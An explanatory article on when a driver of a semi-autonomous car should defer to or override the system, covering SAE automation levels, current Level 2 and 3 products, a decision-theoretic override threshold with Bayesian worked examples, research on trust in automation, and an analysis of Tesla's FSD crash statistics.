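# When a driver should trust the car's judgement over their own: performance figures, other reasons, and liability in semi-autonomous driving

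## What does the driver of a semi-autonomous car have to decide?

A semi-autonomous car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for long stretches but still needs a person at the wheel to supervise or take over. Simpler systems hold the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, while newer ones drive whole trips. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes an ordinary city journey in which the driver enters a destination and switches the system on, and the car then steers, brakes, chooses lanes and handles junctions all the way there. The driver watches the road, tries to understand what the car is doing and stays ready to take control instantly. On most trips, according to the paper, the car needs no help.

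The driver's remaining task is mostly judgement. At any moment, they can defer to the system or override it. Deferring means letting the system's decision stand when the driver could act otherwise, and it includes doing nothing. Overriding means replacing that decision with the driver's own by steering, braking or accelerating.

### Levels 2 and 3

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation with J3016, a standard from SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and two concern private cars that still need a person at the wheel. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away but must take over when prompted. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's are Level 4, where nobody on board has to be ready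 to take over.

A level in SAE's J3016 records how the maker has divided the work between driver and system, and so who is responsible for noticing a truck stopped ahead. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's safety case for European regulators, quotes the relevant clauses, which say that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and that the levels imply no ranking by merit or technical sophistication. Tesla has an obvious interest in the point, since it sells a Level 2 system that drives through city centres, but the wording is SAE's. Writers on the subject often treat the levels as grades instead. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), for example, describes J3016 as a framework for classifying the capabilities of automation.

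Mercedes-Benz and BMW have each developed a Level 2 system that covers far more driving than their Level 3 system. The American version of Mercedes's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only on particular highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*). The company's new Level 2 system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, changes lanes in town, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must watch the traffic at all times (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). BMW's Level 3 system works only up to 37 mph, while its Level 2 system works up to 81 mph (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*).

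Mukherjee and colleagues quote guidance from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, which acknowledges that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver. Someone whose Level 2 car has driven flawlessly for a month may be right about how well it drives but still wrong to conclude that they can read their messages while it does. The level also affects who is liable. A Chinese official quoted in China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) says that liability rests with the driver at Level 2, and that the carmaker and its suppliers may share it at Level 3.

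### The systems people use

In late 2026, nearly everyone who faces these decisions drives a Level 2 car. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on city streets as well as highways. Tesla counted 1.74 million paying customers worldwide in the third quarter, and about 75% of the new cars it delivered in North America had the system, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). The count a year earlier, which includes owners who bought the software outright but not free trials, was 1.04 million, based on figures in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). Most Teslas still don't have FSD. In *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers*, Stumpf put the share that did in July at about 15% of all the cars Tesla had ever delivered.

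The system is spreading outside North America under the name Tesla Assisted Driving. Twelve EU countries allow it, and an EU committee may vote on wider approval on 15 December. Tesla began a rollout in China on 4 December, requiring drivers to keep both hands on the wheel. Owners still have to supervise the system, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders in December that a version without supervision would work worldwide in 2027. In April he had said that customers would probably have it by the end of 2026.

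General Motors and Ford sell narrower systems, which work on highways the companies have mapped or approved in advance. On those highways, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. InsideEVs' *Cadillac Is Bringing GM’s Super Cruise Hands-Free Driving System To Europe* reports that roughly 750,000 vehicles in North America have GM's Super Cruise, and that GM expects more than 850,000 users by the end of the year. GM's own data, in Auto.cz's *Vozy General Motors najely více než miliardu mil bez držení volantu*, show that drivers average 24 minutes hands-free, and that 85% switch the system on at least once a month and more than half at least once a week.

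Ford's BlueCruise was in 1.2 million vehicles by January, according to 森脇 (2026), in *フォード、新型EV向けハンズフリー運転システムを2027年導入へ…CES 2026*. BlueCruise users passed a billion hands-free miles this autumn, according to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Neither figure is directly comparable with Tesla's, which counts people who have paid, while Ford counts cars with the equipment. Ford owners have to start paying after a three-month trial, so BlueCruise must be going unused in some of those cars.

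Carmakers have meanwhile pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz took the first orders for Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 but left it out of the updated S-Class this year, and BMW dropped its own system from the updated 7 Series. Both blamed weak demand, as few customers would pay for a system that let them look away from the road in slow highway traffic. By October no passenger car with "eyes-off" technology was in production, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026). GM and Ford aim to introduce it in 2028.

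China is a partial exception. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* reports that in December 2025 the industry ministry approved two Level 3 sedans for designated roads, one in Beijing at up to 80 km/h and one in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. A manager at Changan, which makes the Chongqing car, said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*, published in February, that only the trial's operators may drive them. A second batch of approvals is in preparation, according to IT之家's *启境 CEO 刘嘉铭称 L3 是下一代智能汽车分水岭，并非 L2 简单升级* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) shows that BYD, another large maker, is still at the testing stage. Some Chinese showrooms already offer cars with a "Level 3 architecture", but unwire.hk's *賽力斯問界發布 L3 自動駕駛架構 「脫手脫眼」核心體驗須絕對安全* (2026) warns that having the hardware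 does not give buyers permission to use Level 3 on the road. It seems that private buyers cannot get a new Level 3 car this month, although the cars that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold earlier are presumably still around.

### Three choices, and a drive that contains them

Talk of "trusting the car" runs together three choices that come at different moments and allow very different amounts of time.

The driver first has to decide whether to switch the system on for a stretch of road, and can think this over. They know the road, the weather and how tired they are, and they lose little by leaving the system off.

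Once the system is on, the driver has to decide whether to allow or stop each manoeuvre. The car will act unless the driver intervenes, and there may be only a second or two in which to do so. Drivers can err by doing nothing while the car makes a mistake, or by taking over when it was driving well. GM studies both errors in a simulator near Detroit. Maureen August, a senior manager there, told the Associated Press that GM wants its alerts to come early enough for a driver to take over, and also wants drivers not to intervene when the car can handle the situation. An override can be as small as a press on the accelerator, which cancels the car's slowing for a speed camera in the newest version of Tesla's software.

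With a takeover request, the system hands full control back to the driver, who then has little option to defer to it. The driver decides whether to respond and how, for example by driving on or by braking. Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022) explains that Drive Pilot gave the driver at most ten seconds to respond before the car made an emergency stop, so ignoring the request amounted to choosing to stop on the motorway. A Level 2 driver cannot count on a request and may have to notice for themselves when to take back full control.

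All three decisions came up in a single morning in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a test of an unreleased hands-free Level 2 system in a large Mercedes SUV near San Francisco. The reviewer chose to switch the system on in thick traffic on Interstate 880. They turned on the cruise control, waited for the symbol showing that hands-free driving was allowed, which was hard to make out in bright sun, and let go of the wheel when it appeared.

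The car then made its way through the traffic, sometimes assertively, and moved right in good time for the exit. The reviewer didn't override those lane changes. But once the system missed a car coming up fast on the left and began to move into its path, and the reviewer grabbed the wheel. After an override, it often took 10 to 20 seconds before hands-free driving was available again. This short delay gives a driver some reason to hesitate before overriding the system again.

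Several times, the car also suddenly alerted the reviewer to put their hands on the wheel, although little was happening on the road. The reviewer was already watching and could easily comply. A Level 3 driver in the middle of an email would have had only those ten seconds to work out where the other cars were and what had gone wrong.

The reviewer was reasonable both to switch the system on that morning and to overrule it a few minutes later, so it would be unfair to say simply that they trusted or distrusted the car. A driver has to judge each of these choices separately, even after getting the previous one right.

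### What the car permits

Every system has operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its maker designed it (in technical writing, the operational design domain). Many systems will not start outside these conditions, so the driver cannot always choose to use them. According to SDNA's *Οδηγήστε... hands free*, before BlueCruise allows hands-free driving, the car checks that it is on an approved motorway, the lane markings are clear and the driver is looking ahead. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) lists construction zones, toll plazas, rain and wintry conditions below 3°C as situations in which BMW's Level 3 system did not work.

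FSD (Supervised) has much looser limits. Tesla's demonstration videos show it driving in rain, snow and poor visibility and through construction zones. Tesla owners have to decide for themselves whether to use it in a downpour, whereas BMW's engineers made that decision in advance for their system. So drivers using FSD have to supervise it constantly and also have more responsibility for deciding when to switch it on. Tesla acknowledges that weather, darkness and traffic may influence when its customers use the system, which makes its crash figures harder to interpret.

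The other limit is driver monitoring. The car uses a camera aimed at the driver's face, sometimes with a sensor in the steering wheel, to infer whether the driver is paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, set out what this equipment should do in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Within 10 seconds of the driver's attention lapsing, the car should give two kinds of alert at once, such as a sound and a light. Before 20 seconds it should add a third kind or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing in any case. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system for the rest of the trip. IIHS tested 14 systems in early 2024 and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Makers have changed their software since,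 so those ratings are out of date, but the sequence still fairly describes how monitoring works. In a Tesla, it ends with the warning "Take Over Immediately" and a controlled stop.

Driver monitoring can prevent a driver who has stopped watching the road from deferring to the car. It is much worse at detecting whether a driver whose eyes are open has understood the traffic. Ford's system immediately detected when IIHS engineers covered the driver's face, but it did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with another task.

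The maker also decides how strict the monitoring is. Tesla has made it less strict for the faster driving profiles that drivers can choose, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). In Europe, however, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to tighten a speed setting. Drivers can now set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts.

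Within these limits, the driver still has to decide when it is better to defer to the system than to act on their own judgement. Is the system's measured performance enough to base that decision on, or do other reasons count? If the decision turns out badly, who is liable, and does it help the driver that they had relied on the system many times before without harm?

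## When is it rational to let the car decide?

According to decision theory, a driver should let the car decide when the expected loss from deferring, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, is smaller than the expected loss from overriding. Deferring leads to a loss only if the car is making a mistake, while overriding does so mainly if it isn't. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies the same reasoning to whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Its criterion combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are, which is much the same information a supervising driver needs.

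### The override threshold

Let p be the probability that the car is about to err, L the loss if the error goes uncorrected, and c the cost of a needless override. Assume for now that an override always works, and that it costs nothing when the car really was making a mistake. The expected loss from deferring is then pL, and the expected loss from overriding is (1 − p)c. Overriding is the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

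p > c/(c + L)

Only the ratio between c and L matters, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose L, the loss from an uncorrected error, is 100. For a gentle press on the brake when nothing was wrong, c might be 1, mostly for discomfort and a small risk from the car behind. Braking then makes sense whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. A hard swerve could send the car into a barrier or another lane, so c might be 50, and swerving makes sense only when p is above 50/150, or about 33%. These values are invented, but most reasonable changes to them would still leave a wide gap between the two thresholds, in which p is high enough to justify braking but not swerving.

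These thresholds depend on the circumstances. With a lorry close behind on a wet road, c might be 10 even for gentle braking, which raises the braking threshold to about 9%. If an override works only half the time, and does no further harm when it fails, it saves half of L on average, so the original thresholds for braking and swerving rise to about 2% and 50%. A swerve is also dangerous when the car really is making a mistake. A driver who counts that danger whether the car is right or wrong should compare pL with c directly, which again gives 50% for the swerve.

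After a takeover request, the driver can no longer defer to the car, but can compare the drawbacks of driving on, slowing down and stopping in the same way.

### How much a suspicion is worth

Drivers can't observe p. They notice that the car is drifting, or braking later than they would, and have to judge how likely it is that something is wrong. Three rates determine the answer. The car's error rate, q, is how often it errs in moments like this one. The driver's hit rate, h, is the share of those errors that they notice. Their false-alarm rate, f, is the share of the car's correct moments in which they suspect an error anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

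p = qh / (qh + (1 − q)f)

Suppose the car errs once in 10,000 moments, and the driver notices 90% of its errors but also suspects an error in 0.1% of the moments when it is driving correctly. In a million moments, the car errs 100 times and the driver notices 90 of them. In the remaining 999,900 moments, the driver has about 1,000 false suspicions. So only 90 of their roughly 1,090 suspicions are right, and p is about 8%. The driver should not swerve on such a suspicion but should brake, even though about eleven in twelve suspicions will be false.

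The figure is only 8%, even for such an observant driver, because errors are so rare that even occasional false suspicions outnumber them. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba described the same problem with automatic collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). Even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming, because collisions are so rare.

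If the car becomes ten times better and the driver stays the same, only about 9 in 1,009 of the driver's suspicions are right, so p is 0.9%, just under the threshold for even gentle braking. If the car instead becomes ten times worse, p rises to 47%.

| How often the car errs | Chance that a suspicion is right | Brake gently (above about 1%)? | Swerve hard (above about 33%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 moments | 47% | Yes | Yes |
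| Once in 10,000 moments | 8% | Yes | No |
| Once in 100,000 moments | 0.9% | No, by a small margin | No |

The car's average reliability is only the starting point for this calculation, and the driver's evidence can move the estimate a long way. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that the car is erring equal the odds beforehand multiplied by h/f. This ratio is the strength of the evidence, or how many times more often the driver has such a suspicion when the car is erring than when it isn't. In the example it is 900. With the original car, the driver needs evidence of strength 100 to brake and 5,000 to swerve. With the car that is ten times better, they need evidence ten times as strong, 1,000 to brake and 50,000 to swerve.

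Evidence that the system is making a mistake varies greatly in strength. A feeling that the car is a little close to the kerb might be only two or three times as common when the system is making a mistake as when it isn't. A driver would almost never see a stationary truck in plain view two seconds ahead, with the car not slowing, if the system were working properly. When the Mercedes began to move into the path of a fast car, what the Engadget reviewer saw was strong enough evidence to outweigh any plausible record of good driving.

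The car's error rate, q, also varies with the situation. An average over all driving mixes empty motorways with roadworks in the rain, so q should be the rate for the conditions the driver is in. If a car that errs once in 10,000 moments overall errs once in 1,000 among traffic cones, the suspicion that justified only braking on the motorway justifies swerving among the cones. Drivers will rarely know q in such detail, and they know even less about their own hit and false-alarm rates, which researchers have had to measure in simulators and on the road. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which way a judgement should move than for calculating a percentage at the wheel.

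It also explains why doing nothing is nearly always right. When the driver in the example is watching and sees nothing odd, the chance that the car is making a mistake falls to about 1 in 100,000. If they are looking at their phone, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, because they wouldn't notice a mistake even if there were one.

### Switching the system on

Before a trip, the driver has no suspicious manoeuvre to weigh, so they have to rely mostly on averages. They should switch the system on if they and the system together would do better than the driver alone on the same roads and in the same conditions. Crash figures for Level 2 cars are meant to measure this joint performance. The system's performance on its own is the wrong measure because a Level 2 car needs a driver to supervise it.

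Suppose the driver brakes gently at every suspicion and that this always works. With the system on, the expected loss per moment is q(1 − h)L for the errors the driver misses, plus (1 − q)fc for needless braking. With the original numbers, each term is about 0.001, for a total of 0.002. Driving manually, the same person has an expected loss of mL, where m is how often they make an equally serious mistake. The two options are equal when m is 1 in 50,000. This car errs five times as often as a driver at that break-even point, but the driver catches nine in ten of its errors, so the system can be worth switching on even for someone who drives better than it does.

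The result depends heavily on how well the driver supervises. If they catch only half of the car's errors, the loss with the system on triples to 0.006, and the system is worth using only for someone who errs more than about once in 17,000 moments when driving manually. A person who makes a serious mistake every 30,000 moments should therefore use the system only if they are going to watch it closely. Tiredness worsens both driving and supervision, so whether a tired driver gains from the system depends on which suffers more.

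A car that makes fewer errors does not always make driving safer. If it errs a tenth as often but its driver has stopped watching, just as many errors get through as when the driver of the original car caught nine in ten. But a driver who keeps braking the better car at every faint suspicion has an expected loss of 0.0011 per moment, slightly more than the 0.0010 they would have if they never intervened. A driver who keeps watch and intervenes only on strong evidence would have a lower expected loss than either.

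Alerts also affect how well the driver and car perform together. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person helped by automation may do better than that person alone only when the automation's false-alarm rate is fairly low. A driver who keeps getting prompts to hold the wheel when little is happening, as in the Mercedes, may learn to take them less seriously.

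People also make this choice badly for simpler reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats it as a comparison between the utilities of automated and manual control. Operators may misjudge those utilities or fail to notice that they have a choice. A driver who switches on the automation every morning on the motorway could easily do the same on the first morning of snow.

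### Meehl and the broken leg

The classic case for trusting a statistical record over personal judgement comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared experts who weighed up each case with simple formulas that turned past frequencies into predictions. The formulas generally did at least as well. Researchers continued to make such comparisons for decades. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, covers 136 studies from many fields, and the expert's informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

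When a driver knows nothing specific about a junction, the average for similar junctions is the best guide available, and a driver who ignores it will make more mistakes over a year. Some of Meehl's contemporaries thought it was a fallacy to apply averages to single cases. Gordon Allport objected that, even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Drivers reason the same way when they insist that an average can't apply to the junction in front of them, and they have a point if they know something about that junction.

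Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the professor then breaks a leg. Any sensible person who learned this would abandon the formula, because the broken leg is easy to check, too unusual for anyone to have built into the formula, and strong enough evidence to outweigh almost any starting point. Similar evidence on the road might be a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress sliding off the roof of the van in front.

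People tend to overrule automated advice more often than they should. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. In every version of the experiment, whatever explanation came with the advice, participants would have done better by always following the AI. They kept overruling it, though even an ideal decision-maker who knew exactly when to do so would have done only marginally better than the AI. Guo and colleagues add that many other studies have found that human-AI teams do worse than the AI alone.

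This is a good reason for drivers to distrust their hunches, but it applies only partly to driving, because Meehl's comparisons measure accuracy and a driver cares about losses. An expert who overrules a formula and is wrong eleven times out of twelve is a bad forecaster, but a driver who brakes gently and is wrong just as often may still be acting correctly, since needless gentle braking usually does little harm. Meehl's warning applies much more strongly to swerving, because a needless swerve is itself dangerous.

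Drivers may also have information that the system lacks. In Meehl's example, the formula fails because its inputs don't include the fact about the leg. A car's cameras probably do record the mattress on the van, but the driver often can't tell whether the software has recognised it as a hazard, so they should look for signs in the car's behaviour. If the car has begun to slow, it has probably registered the hazard, and overriding it gains little. The hazard and the car's failure to respond are both evidence for overriding it if it is still accelerating.

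Meehl's advice fits best when the driver is deciding whether to switch the system on. They have no manoeuvre to react to yet, so they have time to check for a broken leg, such as a dirty camera or a closed road. If they find none and have a good record for the system in these conditions, they should be wary of a vague feeling that today is different.

### What appropriate reliance means

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They use "abuse" for cases where designers and managers introduce automation without proper regard for its effect on the people who work with it. Deferring when p is above the threshold counts as misuse, and overriding when p is below it counts as disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common because designers set the alarm's sensitivity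 without considering how rare the danger is. These false alarms follow the same arithmetic as the suspicious driver's mistakes.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See examine why people rely on automation inappropriately (misuse) or reject it (disuse). They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do. In one of their examples of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their examples of disuse include paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

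Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust has good resolution, in their terms, if a large change in the system's capability produces a large change in trust. It has high functional specificity if a driver can trust the lane-keeping while doubting how the car handles traffic lights, and high temporal specificity if it changes from moment to moment, for example when a low sun dazzles a camera. A driver whose trust is right on average but never varies is applying the average q of the override rule everywhere, and so will defer too much at roadworks and too little on a clear motorway.

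Calibrated trust differs from caution. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. This is a single, surprising result, but Lee and See connect it with evidence that trusting people are also better at judging who deserves their trust.

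They also distinguish between trust based on the system's past performance, on an understanding of how it works, and on a belief about what its designers meant it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A driver whose confidence comes entirely from a hundred good trips can't tell whether the next road is like the earlier ones. If they also know that the system depends on lane markings, they can check whether the road has clear ones.

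None of this settles when a particular act of reliance was appropriate. The usual answer is that people should follow an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review published in April, still starts from this standard. It describes the ideal outcome, but it is useless as advice because a driver who knew whether the car was right would have nothing to decide. It also leads to odd judgements in hindsight. By this standard, the driver who braked on an 8% suspicion relied on the car too little eleven times out of twelve, although they followed the best available policy every time.

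Guo and colleagues avoid this by judging decisions against what a rational person could have achieved with the same information. They define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. Their baseline is the better result from either always following the AI or always following one's own judgement. Their benchmark is the result of choosing the better option case by case, given everything the person could observe. The difference between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining human and machine can add.

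Someone can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too seldom overall, which causes reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which causes discrimination loss. Two drivers might each override their cars twenty times a month, which happens to be the ideal number. One does it at roadworks and when other cars cut in, while the other does it whenever the car takes a bend faster than they would like. Neither has any reliance loss, but the second has a lot of discrimination loss, which a count of overrides would not reveal.

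The distinction changes how Guo and colleagues read an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either would have alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis found that participants did follow it somewhat too often, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. If drivers are similar, telling them to trust the car more or less will achieve little, because they need to know where it fails.

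### Deciding in a second or two

A driver whose car is drifting towards a lorry has no time to work through Bayes' rule. Pilots face a similar problem when an engine fails during take-off, so they follow a rule that settles most of the decision in advance. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the standard rule. Each take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on such things as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. Below V1 the pilot rejects the take-off, and from V1 onwards they continue and then make an emergency landing. Even with this simple rule, the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft.

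Inagaki also calculated the expected losses, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot may hesitate, and in between it depends on the circumstances. In experiments, clearer cockpit displays did not fully make up the difference between the pilot and the computer. A person's judgement becomes less useful as the time to use it runs out, even if it would have been excellent with ten more seconds. For cars, *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes algorithms that use decision analysis to manage driving modes and warn the driver, and tests them in a simulated case study.

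Driving has no single decision threshold like a pilot's V1, because a car can go wrong in too many ways. But a driver can still make part of the decision in advance, because the risks of braking and swerving differ so much. If no one is close behind, a real doubt is enough reason to brake gently. Before swerving, the driver should be able to see what they are avoiding. This rule requires no calculation while driving and roughly matches the thresholds.

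Braking early also gives the driver more time to learn whether the car is erring. A driver who is 8% sure that it is might notice another clue within the next second, one that is ten times as likely if the car is erring as if it isn't. If this clue doesn't merely repeat the first, p rises to about 47%, and a swerve becomes reasonable. If the new clue points the other way, the driver has lost almost nothing by braking. Waiting without braking would have given them the same information but left less road in which to act on it.

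In practice, drivers seem to accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, then take over. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses a model of this process by Kamaraj and Lee, in which the evidence is the difference between how the car follows the vehicle ahead and how the driver would have followed it. Someone who likes a long gap will therefore eventually take over from a car that is driving safely with a shorter one. This process could be a fast substitute for Bayes' rule if the evidence measured only danger, but in the model it reflects a difference in style at least as much. If the model is right, drivers should be most suspicious of their urge to intervene when the car is merely driving differently from how they would.

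Drivers also seem to want help most when they are short of time. In the experiments for *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), participants had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to decide whether to take over from an automated driving system that was avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. In interviews afterwards, they said they most needed the system to step in when they had too little time to decide and when there was more to gain or lose. Interviews are weak evidence of what works, but these preferences agree with Inagaki's result.

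Fast judgements can be good ones. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* sets Meehl's findings beside research on simple heuristics, which suggests that people are often very good at solving the problems they usually meet, in the form in which they usually meet them. It describes the two as hard to reconcile, and raises the possibility that comparisons of experts with formulas don't reflect natural conditions. In driving, the two may conflict less than they seem to. An experienced driver has seen thousands of cars cut in and can probably trust their reading of the next one, but they have seen very few software errors. Their instincts are therefore likely to be much better at recognising a dangerous situation than at judging whether the system is already dealing with it.

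Drivers are also likely to be slow to adjust as the software changes. In laboratory detection tasks, people become more reluctant to report something when it becomes rarer, but usually by less than they should. Just after a major update, a driver may keep braking at suspicions that made sense with the old version, or may have heard that the new one is superb and stop acting on them too soon.

The driver must therefore have formed the kind of trust that Lee and See describe before they need it. In the moment, that trust serves as q in the formula, and the driver has no time to revise it. But on the approach to roadworks, they have time to remind themselves that the car is less reliable there, move a foot to the brake and decide to slow down at the first sign of trouble.

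## What do crash figures say about who drives better?

The crash averages that Tesla owners hear most about come from Tesla. Its cars in North America travelled 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD (Supervised) switched on, according to twelve-month figures that the French news site Tesla Mag took from the company's safety report in October 2026. A major collision is a crash in which an airbag or another one-use restraint fires, regardless of who was to blame. Teslas that people drove by hand, with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, travelled 2.0 million miles per major collision. Tesla estimates the average for all American vehicles at 0.66 million.

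### Nine times safer, or three

A driver deciding whether to switch FSD on is choosing between FSD and driving the same Tesla by hand, so the relevant ratio is 6.0 to 2.0, or about 3. Tesla advertises the comparison with the American average, which gives nine times fewer major collisions. The rest of that ninefold gap is between hand-driven Teslas and the average American vehicle, so FSD can't have caused it.

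Much of that remainder comes from comparing unlike things. Reuters (2026) found that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack safety features that are now common. For its own cars, Tesla also counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to deploy an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, rechecked an earlier claim of a tenfold gap for Reuters by counting only airbag crashes for both groups, and the gap shrank to about threefold.

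Benedetti's factor of three compares Teslas using FSD or the older Autopilot with all American vehicles, while the factor of three in October's figures compares FSD with hand-driven Teslas. If Tesla's figure for the average American vehicle still includes tow-away crashes, as it did in May, correcting it would raise it to roughly 2 million miles per crash, about the same as for a hand-driven Tesla. That would be a poor result for such new cars, though it would fit with the insurance records cited by Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in which Teslas' injury claims are unremarkable.

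According to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Tesla manager sent Swedish officials a presentation in April with the inflated claim that cars on FSD go more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, which had just approved the system, said it does its own tests and doesn't rely on marketing claims or external statistics.

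### The mix of miles

Even the ratio of 3 may owe something to where people use the system. Suppose that automated and manual driving are equally safe, and that each leads to 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.0 in cities. Drivers do 80% of their automated miles on highways but only 30% of their manual miles. The overall rates are then:

Automated: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36

Manual: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76

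In this invented example, automation seems to halve the crash rate, although switching it on would not prevent any crashes on any road. Real crash rates also differ between roads. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove but had only 10% of the crashes, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024).

The solution is to compare crash figures for the same type of road. Tesla did this in its safety case for European regulators, using North American data from January to October 2025. Arterials here are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within towns, and local roads are those people use only to reach an address.

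| Type of road | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Same, driven by hand | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower | 22% | 33% |
| Local | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower | 4% | 11% |

The manually driven cars all had active safety features. FSD has a lower collision rate on every type of road, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. Even on local roads, where FSD had only 49 major collisions, the 95% confidence interval puts its rate 21% to 55% lower.

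Across all roads, the hand-driven cars in this filing crashed 2.5 times as often as those on FSD. If FSD had covered the same mix of roads as the hand-driven cars, the ratio would have been about 1.9, so the mix of roads explains a good part of FSD's advantage, but far from all of it. A similar correction would probably lower October's ratio of 3 to between 2 and 3.

The same effect can make a system appear to be getting worse. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal crash reports that FSD's safety has deteriorated. But Motorhead also notes that the non-highway share of FSD's miles rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's reports of November 2025 and October 2026. At the rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall rate of major collisions by about 7% even if it drove as well as before on every road.

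The country affects crash rates about as much as the system does. People driving Teslas by hand on European highways had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, almost the same as FSD's 0.118 on American highways. On local roads the difference was also too small to distinguish from chance, though FSD in America still did better than European hand driving on arterials and collectors. An owner in Utrecht therefore can't assume that FSD would halve their risk, as it seems to in Ohio.

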